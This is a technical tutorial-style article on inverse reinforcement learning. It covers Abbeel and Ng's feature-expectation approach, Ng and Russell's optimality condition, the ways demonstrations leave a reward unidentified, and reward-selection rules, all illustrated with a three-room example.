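# Why inverse reinforcement learning cannot pin down a reward, and Abbeel and Ng's worst-case answer

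## Learning a task from an expert whose reward is unknown

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from observed behaviour, a reward function that would account for it.

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which named two uses for a solution: passing a skill from an expert to a machine, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, a difficulty that has occupied the field ever since. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse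 Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) looked for behaviour that would do about as well as the expert's under any reward in a certain class that the expert might have, rather than trying to identify the right one.

### States, policies and value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A start distribution gives the probability that an episode begins in each state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. The reward function R assigns a number to each state. Everything except R makes up the environment, which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R.

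A policy is a rule giving, for each state, the probability of each action. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards that it collects from the start distribution:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

where π is the policy and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through.

Suppose an agent moves among three rooms, A, B and C. Each action names a room, and the agent is always in that room at the next step. Every episode starts in A, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward depends only on the room. An agent that always chooses B collects A's reward once, at step 0. From step 1 onwards it collects B's reward with weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. So the value of "always go to B" is A's reward plus nine times B's. An agent that stays in A collects A's reward with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10.

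The discount keeps an endless sum finite. If no reward is larger than 1 in absolute value, as Abbeel and Ng assume, no value can be larger than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the three rooms, where γ = 0.9. The discount also makes early rewards count more than late ones. With the same γ, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

### What to ask for when the reward is missing

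Suppose the learner is no longer given a reward but can watch the trajectories of an expert, either a person or a program. In IRL, the learner tries to find the reward function the expert is pursuing. In apprenticeship learning, it tries to find a policy that performs the task as well as the expert does, whether or not it also finds the reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* also treats these as two tasks, a distinction worth keeping even though the names often appear together, as they do in the title of Abbeel and Ng's paper.

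Doing "as well as the expert" is measured by the expert's own reward, which the learner never sees. Under that reward, the learner's loss relative to the expert is the expert's value minus the learner's. Regret is a stricter measure, the best value any policy could achieve minus the learner's value. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An expert who always goes to C has a value of 0.2 + 9 × 0.3 = 2.9, while a learner who always goes to B has 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7, which is the best possible. The learner's regret is zero, and its loss relative to the expert is 2.9 − 4.7 = −1.8, which is negative because the learner does better than the expert.

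Whether a learner can outperform the expert depends on what one assumes about the expert. Ng and Russell assume that the expert's behaviour is optimal for the unknown reward, so a learner can at best match it. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding", so a learner could do better.

Whether someone needs to recover the expert's reward or only to perform the task well depends on their purpose. Abbeel and Ng mention work in biomechanics that explains how primates move their limbs by assuming that the movement minimises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A scientist studying that kind of question wants to know the reward itself, and building a robot arm that reaches as smoothly as a monkey's would not answer the question. An engineer who only wants a car to drive well does not need to know the reward.

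### Why go through a reward at all

Abbeel and Ng's example is highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays away from the curb and far from any pedestrian, holds a reasonable speed, may slightly prefer the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Writing a reward function for driving means giving each of these a weight, and so deciding, for example, how many lane changes an extra metre of following distance is worth. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights. Being able to name the reward in English may not help. Even if a driver is really maximising personal happiness, nobody can write that down as a function of the positions of the cars.

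In practice, Abbeel and Ng report, people adjust the reward by hand until the machine behaves as they want. They base this on conversations with engineers and their own experience with several robots, not on measurements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), still gives the same reason for learning from demonstrations, and adds that a robot may exploit a badly written reward in ways its designer did not want.

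That argument supports using demonstrations, but a learner could copy them without inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning does this by treating the expert's states and actions as examples for supervised learning and fitting a mapping from states to actions. Abbeel and Ng prefer to infer the reward because, they write, the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They do not defend this presupposition at length, but one can check it against cases.

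A reward can describe a task more succinctly than a policy. In one of their experiments, Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, with a reward that depended only on the region. That reward takes 64 numbers to describe, while a policy has to give an action for each of the 16,384 cells. The reward is shorter here because it is the same throughout each region. In the three rooms it is no shorter, since a reward takes three numbers and a deterministic policy takes three actions.

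Gammelli and colleagues illustrate robustness with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has some example routes from an expert. Learning to turn right at a certain intersection doesn't help the robot at an intersection the expert never visited. If it has learnt that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a sensible route there too. Abbeel and Ng make a similar point against methods that reward a robot for staying close to a demonstrated trajectory. These methods suit a robot arm repeating one movement but not highway driving, where the traffic is different every time.

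Transfer concerns a change in the environment or in the learner's body. If room B is locked, the policy "always go to B" is useless, but a learner who knows the expert's actual rewards, 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, can still choose C. An observer who had seen only trips to B might instead have guessed 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Those rewards explain the trips equally well, but with B locked they would keep the learner in A. A reward that fits the demonstrations therefore may not transfer, even though the true reward does.

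Learning a reward first also has a disadvantage, because the learner must then turn that reward into a policy. For this, Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner has access to the environment, without its reward, and an algorithm that can find an optimal policy for any reward. Behaviour cloning in its basic form needs neither.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

To make the problem tractable, Abbeel and Ng restrict the form of the reward. They describe each state s by a list of k features, φ(s), each a number between 0 and 1. On the highway one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

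R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The learner knows the features but not the weights w. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. They note that features can also depend on the action as well as the state without extra difficulty, and Gammelli and colleagues define them that way from the start.

Put this reward into the definition of value:

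V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(s_t) ] = w·E[ Σ γᵗ φ(s_t) ]

where the sums run over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The middle step only substitutes w·φ for R. The last step takes w outside the sum and the expectation, which is legitimate because the weights are the same at every time step and on every trajectory. What remains inside is a vector with one entry per feature, the expected discounted total of that feature under the policy. Abbeel and Ng call it the policy's feature expectations and write it µ(π). So

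V(π) = w·µ(π)

In this product, µ(π) depends on the environment and the policy, and w depends on the reward. An observer can therefore estimate the expert's feature expectations, µ_E, without knowing the reward, by summing the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over trajectories. The loss relative to the expert becomes w·(µ_E − µ(π)), which is zero for every w if µ(π) equals µ_E. The 2004 method relies on this fact. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this formalism, setting up IRL with an MDP whose reward is unspecified, a reward assumed to be linear, and expected feature counts.

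Each of the three rooms has its own indicator feature, so φ is (1, 0, 0) in A, (0, 1, 0) in B and (0, 0, 1) in C. The weights are then the rewards of the rooms, and the entries of µ are the discounted times spent in each. The last column of the table uses the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) from above.

| Policy, starting in A | Rooms visited | µ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | A, A, A, A, … | (10, 0, 0) | 2.0 |
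| Always go to B | A, B, B, B, … | (1, 9, 0) | 4.7 |
| Always go to C | A, C, C, C, … | (1, 0, 9) | 2.9 |
| Alternate between A and B | A, B, A, B, … | (5.26, 4.74, 0) | 3.42 |

The entries of µ sum to 10 in every row, because the agent is always in exactly one room and the discount weights sum to 10. The first entry is at least 1, because every episode starts in A.

With one indicator per state, the linear form can express any reward that depends only on the state, as a weighted sum of the indicators. A highway has far too many states for that, so somebody has to choose a shorter list of features, and that list may not distinguish states the expert values differently. Suppose a single feature that is 1 in B and C and 0 in A replaces the three indicators. "Always go to B" and "always go to C" then both have a feature expectation of 9. If the expert values only B, a learner can match the expert's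 9 and still always go to C. Abbeel and Ng consider the linear assumption fairly unrestrictive when the features are rich enough, and leave automatic ways of finding good features to later work.

### Mixture policies

A mixture policy draws one of two policies at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. If it draws π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are the weighted average λµ(π₁) + (1 − λ)µ(π₂). An equal mixture of "stay in A" and "always go to B" has feature expectations (5.5, 4.5, 0). The same holds for any number of policies, so a learner can reach every weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies it already has without solving the MDP again.

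The draw has to happen once per episode. For example, one policy might keep the agent in its current room while the other always chooses B. Starting from A, their feature expectations are (10, 0, 0) and (1, 9, 0), and a fair mixture again has (5.5, 4.5, 0). If the agent tosses the coin at every step instead, it leaves A for good the first time the always-B policy comes up. The probability of still being in A halves at each step, so A's discounted total drops to 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82, and the feature expectations are about (1.82, 8.18, 0).

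A mixture achieves its value only on average. If room B has reward 1 and the other rooms have reward 0, the fair mixture of "stay in A" and "always go to B" has a value of 4.5, but half of the episodes yield 9 and the other half yield 0. Someone who runs the policy once, on a real road, may care about that difference, but the value defined above does not reflect it.

In the three-room example, mixtures of policies can match the feature expectations of any policy. The points (10, 0, 0), (1, 9, 0) and (1, 0, 9) are the corners of a triangle. The feature expectations of every policy lie in this triangle because the entries are never negative, they add up to 10, and the first is at least 1. The alternating policy lies on the edge between the first two corners. A mixture that stays in A with probability 9/19 and otherwise always goes to B has the same feature expectations. The two behave very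 differently in any single episode, but they have the same value under every reward that depends only on the room.

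## The set of rewards that make one policy optimal

Suppose an observer knows the environment exactly and the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states it never reaches. This is more than any real set of demonstrations contains, so any remaining ambiguity comes from the problem itself, not from a lack of data. Ng and Russell start from this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and characterise all the rewards that make a known policy optimal.

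### Ng and Russell's condition

We assume the reward depends only on the state, and write R for the list of rewards, one per state. V is the list of the expert's values, where V(s) is the reward the expert collects on average when starting in s. We label the actions separately in each state so that the expert's choice is always a₁. For an expert who always goes to B in the three rooms, a₁ is "go to B". For each action a, P_a is the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a.

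The expert collects R(s) now and, from the next step on, the discounted value of wherever it lands:

V = R + γP_a₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because it is the sum of the series I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, which converges when γ is below 1.

Now let the agent deviate once, taking some other action a in state s and following the expert's policy afterwards. This is worth

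Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P_a(s,s′)V(s′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′. By Bellman's optimality principle, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when no single deviation of this kind improves on it, which means that Q(s,a₁) ≥ Q(s,a) for every s and a. R(s) stands on both sides and cancels, and so does the factor γ, as long as it is above zero. What remains is P_a₁V ≥ P_aV, which has to hold in every row. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, takes the proof through the same steps. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

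(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

The observer knows every term in the condition except R, so it is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and each action the expert did not choose there. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) states the condition for an arbitrary policy π by replacing P_a₁ with P_π, the transition matrix under π.

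In the three rooms, with γ = 0.9 and the expert who always goes to B, the values are

V(A) = r_A + 9r_B
V(B) = 10r_B
V(C) = r_C + 9r_B

Going to A instead of B is no improvement if V(B) ≥ V(A), that is, if 10r_B ≥ r_A + 9r_B, which simplifies to r_B ≥ r_A. The comparison with C gives r_B ≥ r_C. Two alternatives in each of three rooms give six inequalities, but only these two are distinct, because each action leads to the same room wherever it is taken. Any discount factor γ between 0 and 1 would give the same two inequalities.

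Feature expectations give the same conditions on the reward. An expert is optimal from the start distribution when w·µ_E ≥ w·µ(π) for every policy π. In the three rooms, the feature expectations of all policies lie in a triangle. A linear function on a triangle is largest at a corner, so it is enough to compare the expert's corner, (1, 9, 0), with the other two, (10, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 9). Subtracting each of these from the expert's corner gives (−9, 9, 0) and (0, 9, −9). The dot product of w with each difference must be non-negative, so r_B ≥ r_A and r_B ≥ r_C.

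### The shape of the set

Each inequality restricts the rewards to one side of a plane through the origin. If a reward satisfies all the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of it, and if two rewards satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two. The set is therefore a convex cone. Amin and Singh also require every reward to lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, which reduces the cone to a convex polytope, a bounded solid with flat faces. In the three rooms, the cone is a wedge whose two flat faces meet along the line of constant rewards, r_A = r_B = r_C.

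If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, B has the largest reward one time in three. Complete knowledge of the expert's policy therefore excludes two thirds of the candidate reward functions, without indicating which of the remaining third is right. Many reward functions must share an optimal policy because they form a continuum, while the three rooms have only 27 deterministic policies. Only three of those (always A, always B, always C) are ever the unique optimum for a reward that depends on the room.

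The zero reward satisfies every inequality with equality, in every environment and for every policy. Amin and Singh point out that watching the same agent in more environments therefore never rules it out. They also show that a learner cannot be required to recognise it. An agent with zero reward may do anything, including always going to B. A learner guaranteed to identify this agent correctly would have to answer "zero" when it saw that behaviour, and would then be wrong about an agent that is rewarded for being in B. Their definition of successful identification therefore lets the learner output anything when the true reward is constant.

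Simply excluding the zero reward achieves very little, since (0, 0.001, 0) is still allowed. An assumption about ties has a similar effect. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider an expert who gives every optimal action some probability. If such an expert always goes to B, then B must be strictly better than the alternatives, so r_B > r_A and r_B > r_C. This rules out the two faces of the wedge and the constant rewards, including the zero reward, which is the best-known example of the ambiguity. The whole interior of the wedge is still allowed, so most of the ambiguity remains.

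### Rewards that depend on the action

Many papers let the reward depend on the action as well as the state. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) defines the feasible set for such rewards. It contains every r(s,a) under which the expert's policy always picks an action with the highest long-run value, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. One can write down every member directly, without solving any inequalities.

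Start with any reward r under which the expert is optimal. Let V(s) now be the best value that any policy can achieve from s, and Q(s,a) the value of taking action a in s and behaving optimally from then on. The advantage A(s,a) is the difference Q(s,a) − V(s). It is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others, since no action can be worth more than the best one. By definition

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′)

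where p(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in s′. Writing V(s) + A(s,a) for Q(s,a) and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) + A(s,a)

So every reward in the feasible set has this form, with A equal to zero on the expert's actions and at most zero on all other actions.

The converse is the more useful half. Choose a number V(s) for each state, with no restriction whatever. Choose A(s,a) to be zero on the expert's actions and anything at or below zero on the others. Then compute r from the formula. Moving one term across, r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) = V(s) + A(s,a). The largest value of the right-hand side over all actions is V(s), because the largest A is zero. The arbitrary numbers V therefore satisfy Bellman's optimality equation

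V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) ]

and this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, namely the optimal values. The expert's actions attain the maximum in every state, so the expert is optimal under r. The formula thus produces all the feasible rewards and no others.

For the room rewards (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 4.7 in A, 5 in B and 4.8 in C. The table shows how the formula produces the reward of 0.2 for every action in room A.

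| Action in room A | V(A) − 0.9 × V(next room) | A(s,a) | r(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 4.7 − 4.23 = 0.47 | −0.27 | 0.2 |
| Go to B | 4.7 − 4.50 = 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Go to C | 4.7 − 4.32 = 0.38 | −0.18 | 0.2 |

Setting V to zero everywhere gives r(s,a) = A(s,a), a reward that is zero for the expert's action and negative for every other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proves that using the optimal advantage as a reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In the three rooms, this reward would be −0.27 for choosing A, 0 for B and −0.18 for C. It is little more than a copy of the policy with penalties for the other actions, but it makes the expert's policy optimal and so belongs to the feasible set, as does the expert's actual reward.

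The formula also works for tasks that last a fixed number of steps if the values, the slack and the reward are indexed by step and the value at the next step replaces γV(s′). *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this version to compare the feasible sets of two environments with different transition probabilities. If a reward explains the expert in the first environment, keeping V and A fixed and substituting the second environment's probabilities gives a reward that explains the same expert there. The new reward may exceed 1 in absolute value even if the old one did not, which matters when a method only considers bounded rewards, but scaling it down does not change which policies are optimal.

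### Counting dimensions

Suppose there are N states and M actions, and the expert is deterministic. A reward r(s,a) is then N × M numbers. The formula has N values of V, which can be any numbers, and N × (M − 1) values of A, one for each action the expert does not take in each state, which can be any numbers that are not positive. The total is N × M, the same as for the reward. No two choices of V and A give the same reward, because solving the decision problem for r recovers both.

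The feasible set therefore has the full dimension of the space of rewards, so knowing the policy does not fix any combination of reward entries exactly. For example, suppose the reward is 0 for going to B and −1 for any other choice in the three rooms. "Always go to B" stays optimal even if all nine entries change at once, each by up to a quarter in either direction. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four moves per cell, the reward has 65,536 entries. Knowing the expert's complete policy leaves 16,384 numbers entirely free and determines only the sign of the other 49,152.

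The exception is when actions tie. If the expert sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both must be optimal, so the advantage is zero for both and the set loses a dimension. Rewards that depend only on the state can also force ties. Consider an expert who alternates between rooms A and B, and who would go to A from C. Going from A to B is optimal only if B is at least as valuable as A, and going back is optimal only if A is at least as valuable as B. The rewards of A and B must therefore be equal, and C's can be no higher, so the set is part of a plane in three-dimensional space. If the reward can depend on the action, A and B no longer need equal rewards, because the agent can be rewarded for alternating.

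An expert who makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they lose more reward, reveals more about the reward than an optimal expert does. The frequencies of the mistakes carry information about how large the slack in A is, while an optimal expert's behavior shows only which actions have no slack.

### Constants and units

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into representational and experimental unidentifiability. The first covers differences between rewards that no behaviour in any environment could reveal, and the second covers other differences that this expert did not reveal in this environment.

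Adding a constant to every reward and changing the units of measurement belong to the first kind. Adding 1 to the reward of every room adds 10 to the value of every policy when γ = 0.9, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies all values by it, which Amin and Singh compare to counting money in dollars or in cents. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that no other change preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Their test subtracts the smallest reward from every entry and then divides by the largest result, so that a non-constant reward runs from 0 to 1. The reward (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two rewards produce the same optimal policies in all these environments exactly when the test gives the same result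 for both.

Adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the agent collects the constant forever. In a task where reaching an exit ends the episode and all rewards stop, an extra 1 per step gives the agent a reason to stay away from the exit.

### Potential shaping

A larger family of harmless changes appears when the reward may depend on the state the agent lands in as well as on the one it leaves. Assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for a move from s to s′ to

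R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative one that follows, leaving −Φ(s₀) in the limit. This depends only on where the agent started, so the change cannot alter which policy is best from any state. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor. If episodes can end, the potential has to be zero in the final states. The 2022 paper *Calculus on MDPs* compares potential shaping to potentials in physics, where the work needed to carry a weight between two points depends on their heights and not on the path.

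Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward apart from shaping and positive linear transformations can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens that result. In tasks that never end, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, because a potential equal to k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to every reward.

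The first two terms of the formula for the feasible set, V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′), are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the states in which the agent might land. This is why V can be chosen freely. Shaping the true reward with its own optimal values as the potential gives the advantage reward discussed above. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Ng, Harada and Russell had suggested this potential as an especially effective one.

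Suppose the room rewards are again (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), B has a potential of 10, and the other rooms have a potential of 0. Stepping from A into B gives a reward of 0.2 + 9 = 9.2. Each further step in B gives 0.5 + 9 − 10 = −0.5, and leaving B gives 0.5 − 10 = −9.5. Starting in A, "always go to B" is worth 9.2 − 9 × 0.5 = 4.7, as before, and is still the best policy. Someone who looked only at the individual rewards might well conclude that the agent likes arriving in B and dislikes being there.

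The guarantee depends on the discount factor. If a more patient learner adopts the shaped reward with γ = 0.99, the steps after the first have a total weight of 99 instead of 9. Always going to B is then worth 9.2 − 49.5 = −40.3, and always going to C is worth 0.2 + 29.7 = 29.9. Under the original rewards, B would be worth 49.7 and C 29.9. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if the expert's behaviour is the same for a reward and its shaped variants, no method that learns from that behaviour can guarantee a reward that works with a different discount factor.

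### What changes when the environment changes

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward preserve its optimal policies in one particular environment, and find a much larger set than shaping and scaling. A second reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the first if there are numbers V(s) for which the formula of the feasible set holds on average over next states, with A zero on the first reward's optimal actions and strictly negative on all others. The choice of V corresponds to shaping, which preserves the optimal policies in every environment, but the choice of A preserves them only in the environment where the expert was observed, because which actions are worse, and by how much, depends on where they lead.

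Even shaping can fail in a new environment if the learner stores the shaped reward as a function of state and action only. Suppose room B is now locked, so the action "go to B" leaves the agent where it is. If the stored reward also depends on the next state, trying to enter B from A gives 0.2 + 0 − 0 = 0.2, the same as under the true reward, and the best plan is to go to C. But a reward stored by state and action only has already been averaged over next states using the old transition probabilities, so its entry for "go to B" in room A is still 9.2. A learner that plans with this entry will stay in A and try to enter B forever. It computes a total of 92 for this plan, but the total under the true reward is 2.0, compared with 2.9 for going to C.

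Letting the reward depend on the landing state avoids this error but introduces another. While the door was open, the action "go to B" never left the agent in A, so the expert's behaviour doesn't restrict the reward for trying to go to B and staying in A. That reward might be 0.2 or a million. When an action has several possible outcomes, behaviour constrains only their average reward. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for changes to the reward that preserve this average. They prove that, for any true reward and any change in transition probabilities, we can freely choose the new expected reward of every state and action whose probabilities changed, and some reward function will have those values while looking identical to the true one in the old environment. The later *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, whether the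 expert is optimal or follows either of two common models of noisy behaviour, its behaviour cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies under changed dynamics.

That proof needs rewards that depend on the landing state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If rewards depend only on the state, or only on the state and action, S′-redistribution changes nothing and their theorem does not apply. The slack in A, however, exists in every version of the problem.

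### States the expert never visits

So far the observer has known the expert's whole policy. But an expert who starts in A and always goes to B never enters C, so demonstrations cannot show what it would do there. Amin and Singh therefore treat a trajectory as a partial policy. A reward is consistent with it if some complete policy that agrees with the expert on the visited states is optimal for that reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) similarly defines the feasible set by requiring the expert's actions to be optimal only in the states that its policy can reach.

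Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in C can be anything, provided C does not become so attractive that the expert should have gone there. Suppose all rewards are zero except that staying in C gives 100 per step. Being in C is then worth 1,000, and an optimal expert in A would go there at once. But if entering C from A or B also carries a penalty of 900 or more, the expert no longer gains anything by going, since the discounted value on arrival is only 900. The reward for staying in C can be arbitrarily high, as long as the penalty for entering rises with it.

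A learner that plans with this reward behaves like the expert as long as it starts in A. If it starts in C, it stays there forever, and the demonstrations give no evidence for or against doing so. This example cannot arise if rewards depend only on the room, because there is then no separate penalty for entering. C's reward must then be at most B's, whether or not the observer knows what the expert would do in C. Restricting the form of the reward can therefore rule out rewards that the demonstrations leave open.

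### Two rewards that agree until B is closed

The rewards (0, 1, 0.9) and (0, 1, −1), listed in the order A, B, C, both satisfy r_B ≥ r_A and r_B ≥ r_C. Both make "always go to B" the only optimal policy, so the expert would behave identically under either, from any starting room. Yet C is nearly as good as B under the first reward and the worst of the three rooms under the second.

Amin and Singh's test shows that the two rewards differ by more than their units. The first reward already runs from 0 to 1. Rescaling the second to the same range, by adding 1 and dividing by 2, gives (0.5, 1, 0). This differs from the first, so the two must lead to different behaviour in some environment. Closing B creates such an environment. An agent with the first reward then goes from A to C and collects 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, while an agent with the second stays in A and collects 0. A learner that mistakes the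 first reward for the second therefore collects 0 instead of 8.1, and one that makes the opposite mistake goes to C and collects −9 instead of 0.

The rewards for the three rooms form a three-dimensional space, and the choice of constant and unit accounts for two of the dimensions. By the same test, every non-constant reward that fits the expert can be shifted and rescaled to the form (x, 1, 0) or (0, 1, y), with x and y between 0 and 1. These rewards form a single path from (1, 1, 0), where A is as good as B, through (0, 1, 0), to (0, 1, 1), where C is as good as B. The observer is missing one number, the reward's position on this path. The expert's trips to B are equally compatible with A being better than C, as in the first half of the path, and with C being better than A, as in the second.

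Whether this matters depends on what the data are for. Skalse and colleagues treat data as sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would have produced the same data also give the same answer for that purpose. Unlimited data on the expert's full policy are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the expert acted, provided the expert takes every optimal action with nonzero probability. Any reward that fits the data will give an optimal policy there, even if it is wrong about A and C. The data are insufficient for deciding how to act with B closed or for finding out what the expert values, and more demonstrations of the same kind cannot help.

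The positive half of that result assumes that the learner plans perfectly. Skalse and colleagues note that practical reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, and suggest that it may be prudent to learn a reward that ranks all policies correctly, not only the best one. The three-room example shows why, even with B open. A learner that plans with (0, 1, 0.9) and settles for "always go to C" gets 8.1 out of a possible 9 under that reward. If the true reward is (0, 1, −1), the same policy is worth −9, the lowest value any policy can have from A.

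## Making the reward unique by a selection rule or by more information

If an expert always goes to B, the possible rewards form a path from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1), but a learner needs a single reward to plan. It can pick one by a rule, or look for observations that would differ depending on which reward is the expert's. A rule always gives an answer, but only the observations provide evidence about whether that answer is the expert's reward.

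### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell adopted a rule. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes "natural heuristics" that prefer rewards separating the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the resulting problem out in full. In the notation of Ng and Russell's condition, it is to maximise

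Σ_s min over a ≠ a₁ of [ (P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to Ng and Russell's condition, which keeps every bracket at zero or above, and to a bound on the rewards:

−Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax for every state s

where P_a(s) is row s of the matrix P_a and ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The bracket is the expected value of the next state under the expert's action minus the same quantity under action a. Its minimum over a is the expert's lead over the next best action in that state, and the program adds up these leads. The weight λ, which the user chooses, sets the price of large rewards. As The Gradient explains, this penalty favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. The bound Rmax is there because doubling every reward doubles every lead, so that with a small λ the objective could otherwise grow without limit.

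In the three rooms with γ = 0.9, the expert's lead is r_B − max(r_A, r_C) whichever room the agent is in. The objective is therefore

3(r_B − max(r_A, r_C)) − λ(|r_A| + |r_B| + |r_C|)

With Rmax = 1, raising r_B from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the first term and λ to the penalty, so it increases the objective as long as λ is below 3. Lowering r_A and r_C together from 0 to −1 also adds 3 to the first term but adds 2λ to the penalty, so it increases the objective only when λ is below 1.5. Lowering just one of them adds nothing to the first term, because the other is then the next best room.

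| λ | Reward chosen | Summed lead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | (−1, 1, −1) | 6 |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| Above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The expert did the same thing in all three rows, so the differences in the answer come from the penalty, not the data. The first two rewards differ only by an added constant and a change of scale, since adding 1 to (−1, 1, −1) and halving the result gives (0, 1, 0). The penalty still differs between them because it measures distance from zero. The choice between them matters only in tasks that can end, where an added constant can change the best policy.

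Both non-zero answers also make A and C equally good. The expert's trips to B are no evidence for this tie, because the program would have produced it whether the expert's reward was (0, 1, 0.9) or (0, 1, −1).

Zhu and colleagues derive the value of λ above which the zero reward is a solution, and suggest choosing λ slightly below it to get the simplest nontrivial reward. In the three rooms, this value is 3. They tested the program on a 16 by 16 grid with λ = 2 and Rmax = 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (a random reward would score about 0), its optimal policy agreed with the expert's in 94 per cent of the cells, and the computation took 1.65 seconds. A rule's performance in such a test depends on whether the true reward has the form the rule favours. According to The Gradient, only one state had a reward in one of Ng and Russell's own examples,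 which is the kind of reward the penalty favours.

The program also fails outright for the expert who alternates between A and B. The rewards of those rooms must be equal, the expert's lead is zero everywhere, and any positive λ makes zero the only solution. Zhu and colleagues expect this result for experts who pursue one subgoal after another, such as an animal in a behavioural experiment. They divide the trajectory wherever the subgoal changes and fit a separate reward to each part, using only the states visited in it. In their demonstration, they choose the dividing points by hand.

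### A margin that depends on how wrong a policy is

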